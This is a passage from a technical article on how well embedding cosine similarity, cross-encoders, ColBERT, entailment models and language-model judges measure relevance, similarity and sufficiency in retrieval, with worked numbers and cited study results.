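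Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt would remove the shared topic, but it would also remove any idea that most of the answers share. If nearly every model compared time to a river, that comparison would be part of the mean, and the centred answers would look diverse. As with the invoice clusters, the average cosine after centring would be close to zero however much the answers repeated each other.

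### Cosine separates ideas only modestly

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem either, because no single threshold suits every prompt. In the labelled data, the typical cosine between different ideas ranged from 0.33 for one prompt to 0.81 for another.

Setting a separate threshold for each prompt would still leave many mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, among answers to the same prompt, a pair that shares an idea has a higher cosine than a pair that doesn't only about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Errors in the language model's labels may have lowered this figure somewhat, but calibration can't raise it, because the mistakes are in how the pairs are ranked. The encoder was fine-tuned and has a low baseline, so neither the first nor the second view easily explains these mistakes.

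Averaging the cosines hides further differences. Suppose answers with the same idea have a cosine of 0.85 and answers with different ideas have one of 0.70. If 41 of 50 answers share an idea and the other nine each have their own, 820 of the 1,225 pairs share an idea, and the average is

0.70 + 0.15 × 820/1,225 = 0.80

Fifty loose rewordings of one idea, with a cosine of 0.80 between every two, can have the same average cosine as a set of answers that contains ten ideas.

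Embeddings can also spread out without a clear increase in the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, then repeated the request with an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective rank of the pooled vectors rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that was not statistically significant. Among the answers that the language model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the model could classify fewer of the poetic answers, which makes the counts less reliable.

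### Matching sentence by sentence

If a single vector for a long answer mostly reflects its topic, comparing smaller pieces might reveal more of what the answer says. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 pairs of answers from Jiang's dataset. Three people rated each pair's overall similarity from 1 to 5, and a day later rated its similarity in meaning and in form separately.

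In one pair, both answers respond to a request for an example of a linear graph, a set of points joined in a single line. The first answer correctly gives the two end points one connection each. The second gives every point two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The first is much longer and includes properties and applications. The cosine between the two answers was 0.852 under Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but the average ratings were 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

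The sentence-based score uses the same encoder as the whole-text cosine:

1. Split both answers into sentences and embed each sentence.
2. For every sentence in the first answer, find the highest cosine with any sentence in the second. Average these values to get P.
3. Do the same from the second answer to the first to get R.
4. Combine them as 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the first answer has three sentences whose best matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the second has two whose best matches score 0.9 and 0.8. Then P = 0.70, R = 0.85 and the result is 0.77. The first answer's extra sentence has no good match, so it lowers the score.

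Sentence matching correlated with people's ratings of meaning at 0.606, compared with 0.417 for the whole-text cosine. Even BLEU and ROUGE-L, older measures that count shared words and word sequences, did better than the whole-text cosine, at 0.538 and 0.525. The encoder therefore seems to capture differences in content that a single vector for the whole answer obscures.

Ninety pairs is a small sample, but the difference between 0.606 and 0.417 is probably real. If we treat the pairs as independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, according to a standard test for correlations measured on the same items. The selection of pairs may exaggerate the difference, though, because Qiu and colleagues excluded the 5% of pairs with the highest whole-text cosines and the 5% with the lowest. This could weaken the correlation for whole-text cosine more than for the other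 measures.

The raters also disagreed a lot about meaning, which limits how well any measure can match their ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only by chance, was 0.329. The average correlation between two raters was 0.445, which implies that a fourth rater would have a correlation of about 0.56 with the average of the other three. Sentence matching did about as well as that fourth rater would, and the whole-text cosine did worse.

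Neither score measures form well. The whole-text cosine had a correlation of only 0.140 with ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Checking whether both answers use lists, or neither does, gave a correlation of 0.590.

Sentence matching also needs its own reference distribution. Randomly paired answers from different prompts scored about 0.44 on sentence matching, compared with 0.11 on whole-text cosine with the same encoder. Sentence matching uses the best match for every sentence, which raises the score even when the answers are unrelated. A sentence-matching score of 0.5 is much weaker evidence of similarity than a whole-text cosine of 0.5.

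### Twenty-five measures and 18 models

Qiu and colleagues then compared answers from 18 language models to 279 prompts, using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. They expressed each measure as a distance and calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_random is the average distance between randomly paired answers, D_between the average between different models' answers to the same prompt, and D_within the average between one model's own answers to the same prompt. N is 1 if different models' answers are as close as one model's own, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

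| Measure | Within one model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-text embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
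| Stock closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The models look more alike when compared by whole-text embedding than by any of the other 24 measures. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

The first half of that conclusion is less secure, because N inherits the problem with random pairs. Suppose two models never shared an idea, and their answers to the same prompt had a cosine of 0.70, close to the reference value from Schaeffer and colleagues. Their distance would be 0.30, and N would still be

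(0.895 − 0.30) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.75

The 0.70 comes from a different encoder, so it only illustrates how N can be high for any measure that responds strongly to topic, even when the answers have little else in common. The models' differences in wording, headings and closing phrases are easier to interpret because a shared prompt does less to make those features alike.

The choice of measure can determine whether models seem to be converging or drifting apart. Qiu and colleagues compared one model a year from each of five families, released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between different families' answers fell by 10.0% when measured by whole-text embedding but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 within-model measures that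 changed significantly.

Part of the rise in the sentence-matching distance may come from length. Differences in answer length between models grew by 31.5%, and a longer answer tends to have more sentences without a good match in a shorter one. Those extra sentences are a difference in content only if they add something new.

### Wrong answers that resemble correct ones

Two different answers to an open-ended writing task can both be good, but in an exam the differences that matter are errors. The embeddings of students' wrong answers can be close to those of correct ones, much as the embeddings of invented answers are close to those of their sources.

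In *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (2024), Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues studied Hebrew answers from 669 Israeli high-school students to two biology questions. One question asked why the carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke makes exercise harder. Experts had checked each answer for 10 or 11 pieces of information, and an algorithm had grouped the answers by what was missing. Experienced teachers confirmed that the groups reflected distinct patterns of error and ranked them by severity. The researchers then embedded the answers with AlephBERT, a raw Hebrew encoder with BERT's architecture.

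In every group, wrong answers had a higher median cosine with the correct answers than with other answers that had the same pattern of errors. The table below shows the results for the smoking question. I derived its last column from the cosines within groups.

| Group of answers | Cosine within the group | Cosine with correct answers | Predicted from scatter alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.920 | – | – |
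| Wrong, mildest errors | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.911 |
| Wrong, second group | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| Wrong, third group | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.898 |
| Wrong, fourth group | 0.874 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Wrong, most severe errors | 0.755 | 0.852 | 0.833 |

Most of the differences between the second and third columns are tiny, but for the most severe errors the gap is almost 0.10.

A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose every answer's vector is a common centre plus a deviation, with all deviations at right angles to the centre and to each other. Correct answers have small deviations and wrong ones have larger deviations. The cosine between answers from two groups is then

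√(cosine within the first group × cosine within the second group)

For the most severe errors, this gives √(0.920 × 0.755) = 0.833, compared with a measured 0.852. The prediction is within 0.02 of the measured value for all 11 groups of wrong answers across both questions. A wrong answer is closest to the correct ones because they lie near the centre, while other wrong answers are scattered in different directions. If each pattern of error shifted answers strongly in its own direction, answers with that error would be closer to each other than the model predicts.

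Clustering the vectors therefore recovered little of the teachers' grouping. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the better of two algorithms scored 0.12 on one question and 0.19 on the other. It found the correct answers moderately well, with F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.67, but no group of wrong answers scored above 0.47.

Anisotropy may contribute more here than in the dispute over language models. AlephBERT is a raw encoder, and Gurin Schleifer and colleagues don't report what unrelated Hebrew texts score, so part of the common centre could be a baseline that all texts share. Subtracting the centre would stop all the other answers from being most similar to the correct ones. But it would not group the wrong answers by error unless the vectors also contained a consistent trace of each error, and the close fit of the simple model suggests any such trace is weak. Gurin Schleifer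 and colleagues note that a larger model might represent the answers in more detail. With these vectors, software that chose feedback using the most similar earlier answer would often match a student who had misunderstood the biology with one who had explained it correctly.

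## Do the replacements judge relevance and sufficiency better?

An embedding model computes a passage's vector before anyone asks a question, so the vector can't reflect which details matter to that question. The main replacements for cosine compare the texts in more detail, or process the passage only after the question arrives. They take more computation, and some fail on the same tasks as cosine.

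### Processing both texts together

A cross-encoder joins the question and the passage into one text and runs a language model on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the score as

s = w · h + b

where h is the final vector of a special token at the start of the joined text, and training sets the weights w and the number b. Attention can now carry information between the two texts. If the question is about the date of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's collapse, the vector for "date" can draw on "7 November 1940" in the passage.

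Cross-encoders usually learn from relevance labels. Some are trained to classify each question-candidate pair as relevant or not, and others are trained with a softmax over the scores of several candidates for the same question. Swapping the question and the candidate can change the score, and an exact copy of the question doesn't automatically get the maximum. A cross-encoder may still give copies high scores if its training never included them as wrong answers.

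A cross-encoder can't process a question and passage together until the question arrives, so searching ten million passages would take ten million runs of the model for each question. Cross-encoders therefore usually reorder a shortlist of perhaps 100 passages, a step called reranking. Even then, *SciRerankBench* (2025) measured about 3.5 seconds per question for two common cross-encoders and 11 seconds for a more elaborate one.

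### A vector for every token

Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, proposed a compromise that encodes the two texts separately but keeps a vector for every token. For each question token, ColBERT finds the highest cosine with any passage token, then adds up these maxima:

S(q, d) = maxⱼ cos(q₁, dⱼ) + … + maxⱼ cos(qₘ, dⱼ)

Suppose we shorten the question to "date", "bridge" and "collapse", and compare it with passages D (the full date) and B (the main span) from the first section:

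| Question token | Best match in D | Cosine | Best match in B | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| date | 1940 | 0.7 | feet | 0.2 |
| bridge | bridge | 0.9 | bridge | 0.9 |
| collapse | down | 0.6 | span | 0.3 |
| Sum | | 2.2 | | 1.4 |

Pooling can lose a detail that this score preserves. If a passage has 50 token vectors at right angles to each other and one of them equals the question's vector, the question's cosine with their average is only 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, but its highest cosine with any single token vector is still 1. This probably helps explain why a multi-vector model did much better than single-vector encoders on LIMIT, Weller and colleagues' dataset of people's likes.

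*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) points out that if identical tokens scored 1 and all others 0, the formula would simply match keywords. ColBERT is a softer version of keyword matching, which suggests its weaknesses. A passage that just repeats the question offers a close match for every question token. ColBERT puts different markers in front of questions and passages, so the same word can get different vectors in each, but the model has to learn to use this difference during training. The score sums over the question's tokens alone, so an extra "not" in the passage lowers it only if attention has changed the vectors of the words around it.

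ColBERT reordered passages more than 170 times faster than BERT cross-encoders, with competitive accuracy. Khattab and Zaharia indexed nine million passages in about three hours on four graphics cards. ColBERT stores a vector for every token, which takes a lot of space. *ColBERTv2* (2021) reduces that space and keeps the same scoring formula.

### Does one text follow from another?

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "The bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940" implies "The bridge collapsed in November 1940", but the second does not imply the first. Cosine similarity gives the same score in both directions and has no separate output for contradiction.

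The results on invented answers are less encouraging. Sinha tested several detectors on answers ChatGPT had invented, with thresholds meant to catch about 95% of them. A combination of two entailment models caught 93% but wrongly flagged 57% of faithful answers, which makes it hardly usable. Embeddings did worse, wrongly flagging 100% of faithful answers, and a cross-encoder, BGE-Reranker-v2-m3, wrongly flagged 99%.

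Sinha describes all of these as "semantic" methods that fail for the same reason, but the cross-encoder's failure has a simpler explanation. Its training rewards relevance, and an invented answer can be highly relevant to its source, so a relevance score shouldn't be expected to reveal it. GPT-4o-mini, the language model judge, did better but still missed a third of the invented answers.

### Grades from a language model

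A language model can grade a passage according to written instructions, so a developer can change the definition of relevance without training a new model. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which language models split long questions into parts, and people checked and edited the results. A passage got a 4 for answering four or more parts, a 3 for two or three, and a 2 for one. A passage that answered none got a 1 if it was related and a 0 otherwise.

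Five research groups submitted 36 sets of automatic grades. The best set matched the human grade 34% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21. Another set matched 32% of the grades but had a kappa of 0.01, practically no better than chance. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of about 0.20 to 0.45 on other collections, and higher agreement when it merged the grades into broader categories. Models therefore seem better at recognising broadly relevant passages than at distinguishing degrees of relevance.

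Automatic grades are more useful for comparing whole search systems. Upadhyay and colleagues found that automatic and human grades produced similar rankings of the systems. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.8, which measures how closely their orders agree. Random mistakes partly cancel over many passages, and a judge that raises every system's grades equally doesn't change their order.

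A judge's generosity matters when a program needs a yes-or-no decision. Precision and recall in the top ten depend on where the judge draws the line between relevant and irrelevant, so a generous judge can distort them even if it ranks the passages correctly. Cosine has the same problem, because its scores can also rank passages correctly without giving a reliable cutoff. *NormasTCU* (2026), which compares language models with human assessors on a Brazilian Portuguese collection, measures the models' average bias separately from how often their grades agree with the assessors'.

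Other errors can favour particular passages or systems:

- Passage length and surface wording influence the grades, according to *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which also found that models often overrate passages with high confidence.
- Small changes to the prompt can change the grades, a problem that *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) tries to avoid by training a small classifier for each topic.
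- A search system that uses a similar model can get an unfair advantage. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a TREC 2024 entry that consistently scored higher under automatic grading than under human grading.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that judges may also prefer text written by language models, and that researchers have barely measured how these biases combine.

When a model disagrees with human assessors, the assessors may be wrong. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, found that reasoning models had no noticeable advantage over embeddings on a standard TREC collection. They then examined passages that the models had accepted and human assessors had rejected, and concluded that most of the rejections were human mistakes. This may be right, but a convincing test would need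 new assessors who don't know which grade came from the model.

### Accuracy, cost and speed

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested ten language models and 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. On human similarity ratings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best embedding model practically tied, with correlations of 0.885 and 0.888. On six retrieval tasks, Gemini scored 64.5 for putting a correct document first, compared with 56.0 for the best embedding model. The collections had only 82 to 415 documents, so Gemini could process each collection whole.

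Replacing cosine thus made systems clearly better at finding answers but no better at measuring similarity, as the third view would predict. But when the task was to match the facts of a legal case to statutes, the best embedding model scored 23.2 and Gemini 14.5, because Gemini picked too many loosely related provisions.

El Assadi and colleagues also used language models to rerank the results of an embedding search. They scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which ranges here from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten.

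| Benchmark | Strong embedding model alone | Best result with reranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRIGHT (questions that require reasoning) | 22.3 | 35.1 |
| BEIR (more ordinary searches) | 63.1 | 60.3 |

A reranker can only help if it judges relevance better than the model that produced the initial ranking. On BEIR, the embedding model had already ranked the passages well, and reranking seems to have made the order somewhat worse.

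One pass through all 37 tasks cost $154 with Gemini and $0.11 with an embedding model of similar overall quality. On the same graphics card, embedding models processed text 2.5 to 736 times as fast as two open language models. Reranking costs less than processing whole collections. The reranker that scored 35.1 on BRIGHT cost $30, and another that scored 33.6 cost $10. BRIGHT has about 1,400 questions, so with 100 candidates per question, the cost is roughly 0.02 and 0.007 cents per candidate. Reranking the same number of candidates per question for a search engine that gets a million questions a day would cost about $7,000 to $21,000 a day.

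A smaller specialised model can rank results better than a larger one while using less computing power. *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026) fine-tuned a cross-encoder with 109 million parameters and tested it on medical procedures. The cross-encoder scored 2.6 points higher on nDCG@3 than a prompted reranker with four billion parameters, and it can run without a graphics card. But the smaller model had training examples from the task, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of such examples than for the merits of either design.

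Language models can also compare two passages at a time and choose the better one. *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) reports that this method beat a cross-encoder on both datasets tested, but took longer. A set of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs, so practical systems need to skip most of the comparisons.

More reasoning doesn't always improve the judgement. When El Assadi and colleagues set Gemini 3 Flash to reason less, its scores rose on all six retrieval tasks. But two of the six models they tested with less reasoning got worse at retrieval.

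### Judging sufficiency

Joren and colleagues used language models to judge whether a text is sufficient to answer a question. Their method doesn't require the correct answer, so it can be used on new questions, whereas an entailment model requires a proposed answer to check. Their definition of sufficiency also covers answers that combine several facts. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't sufficient to say where Bob was born, but it would be if the text added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

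People labelled 115 question-context pairs to test the raters. Many of the insufficient contexts mentioned the person or thing in the question, so a rater couldn't classify them correctly by matching names alone.

| Method | Accuracy | Needs the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example in the prompt | 93.0% | no |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating | 87.8% | no |
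| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 87.0% | no |
| Entailment model | 82.6% | yes |
| Check whether the correct answer appears in the text | 80.9% | yes |

The best rater made eight mistakes, four in each direction. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 96%. Adding one example to the prompt corrected a net seven pairs, so this judge is sensitive to its prompt too. Joren and colleagues didn't test cosine, so we don't know how much worse it would have done on the same pairs.

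This test appears to have no published replication yet. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better, but the low agreement at TREC is a reason to check a model's judgements on each new kind of question. Sufficiency may be easier to judge than relevance, because it requires a yes-or-no decision about whether an answer exists rather than a choice among five grades.

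### What models do with insufficient text

Retrieved text can make a language model less likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Retrieval probably fails more often on harder questions, which may explain part of that increase.

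But instructions can make a model decline questions it could answer correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with an instruction to answer only from the supplied text, which consisted of three true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it got 83.7% of the questions right without any context. This doesn't conflict with the sufficiency tests, because off-topic passages are easier to recognise as useless than the near misses in those tests.

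Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, because they had learned the answer in training, filled in a missing step or guessed correctly. Suppose 60 out of 100 questions have sufficient context, and a model answers 48 of those correctly, plus 16 of the other 40. Answering everything gives 64% accuracy. Declining all 40 raises accuracy on the remaining questions to 80% but loses 16 correct answers.

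Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence in its own answer. A small logistic regression estimates the probability that the answer is wrong:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bc + ks)))

Here c is the confidence from 0 to 1, and s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The software answers only when p is below a chosen limit. With a = 2, b = −3, k = −1 and a limit of 0.3, a confidence of 0.62 is enough if the context is sufficient, but it must be 0.95 if it isn't.

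Combining the sufficiency rating with confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone in the better cases. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, where the regression gave the sufficiency rating no weight. One reason may be that FLAMe, which supplied the ratings, can only process short stretches of text. Long contexts were split into pieces and rated sufficient if any one piece was, so the rating could miss contexts where the answer required facts from two pieces.

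### Cosine selects, a slower method judges

Most systems that use these methods first select a shortlist by cosine or keywords, then apply the slower method to it. This can correct even severe ranking errors. In Myntti and colleagues' test with paraphrased questions, the answer ranked first only 1.4% of the time but was in the top five 77.8% of the time. Perfect reranking of those five passages would put the answer first 77.8% of the time, and doing better would require a longer shortlist.

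Suppose ten passages in a large collection are relevant to a question. A judge accepts 90% of the relevant passages it receives and 5% of the irrelevant ones. Recall is the share of the ten relevant passages that the system finds.

| Shortlist | Relevant passages in it | Recall with a perfect judge | Recall with this judge | Irrelevant passages accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
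| 100 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 on average | 0.95 | 0.86 | 49.5 |

With 100 candidates, improving the judge can recover at most 0.08 of recall, while the first stage has already lost 0.20. A longer shortlist recovers most of that loss but takes ten times as much judging and lets in many more irrelevant passages. The increase in irrelevant passages would probably be smaller in practice, because passages far down the list tend to be easier to reject.

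In the TREC 2025 results, reranking with a language model raised nDCG@30 from 0.601 to 0.646, but recall in the top 100 was 0.2274 both before and after. The reranker reportedly processed 1,000 candidates, but the identical recall suggests that it reordered only the first 100. Broad questions can have far more than 100 relevant passages, so the low recall isn't itself a sign of failure.

Reranking also carried risks there. One group scored 0.646 by combining first-stage methods, while its entries with rerankers ranged from 0.536 to 0.657.

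A more promising way to recover missed passages is to combine two first-stage retrievers that make different mistakes. Upadhyay and colleagues' system combined Arctic-Embed-L, an embedding model, with SPLADE-v3, which represents texts by weighted words. Arctic-Embed-L alone had a recall of 0.159 and SPLADE-v3 alone had 0.210, while the combination reached 0.227. The system merged the two lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage 1/(k + rank) points from each list, where k is a constant, and adds them up. This method uses only the ranks, so the two models can score passages on different scales.
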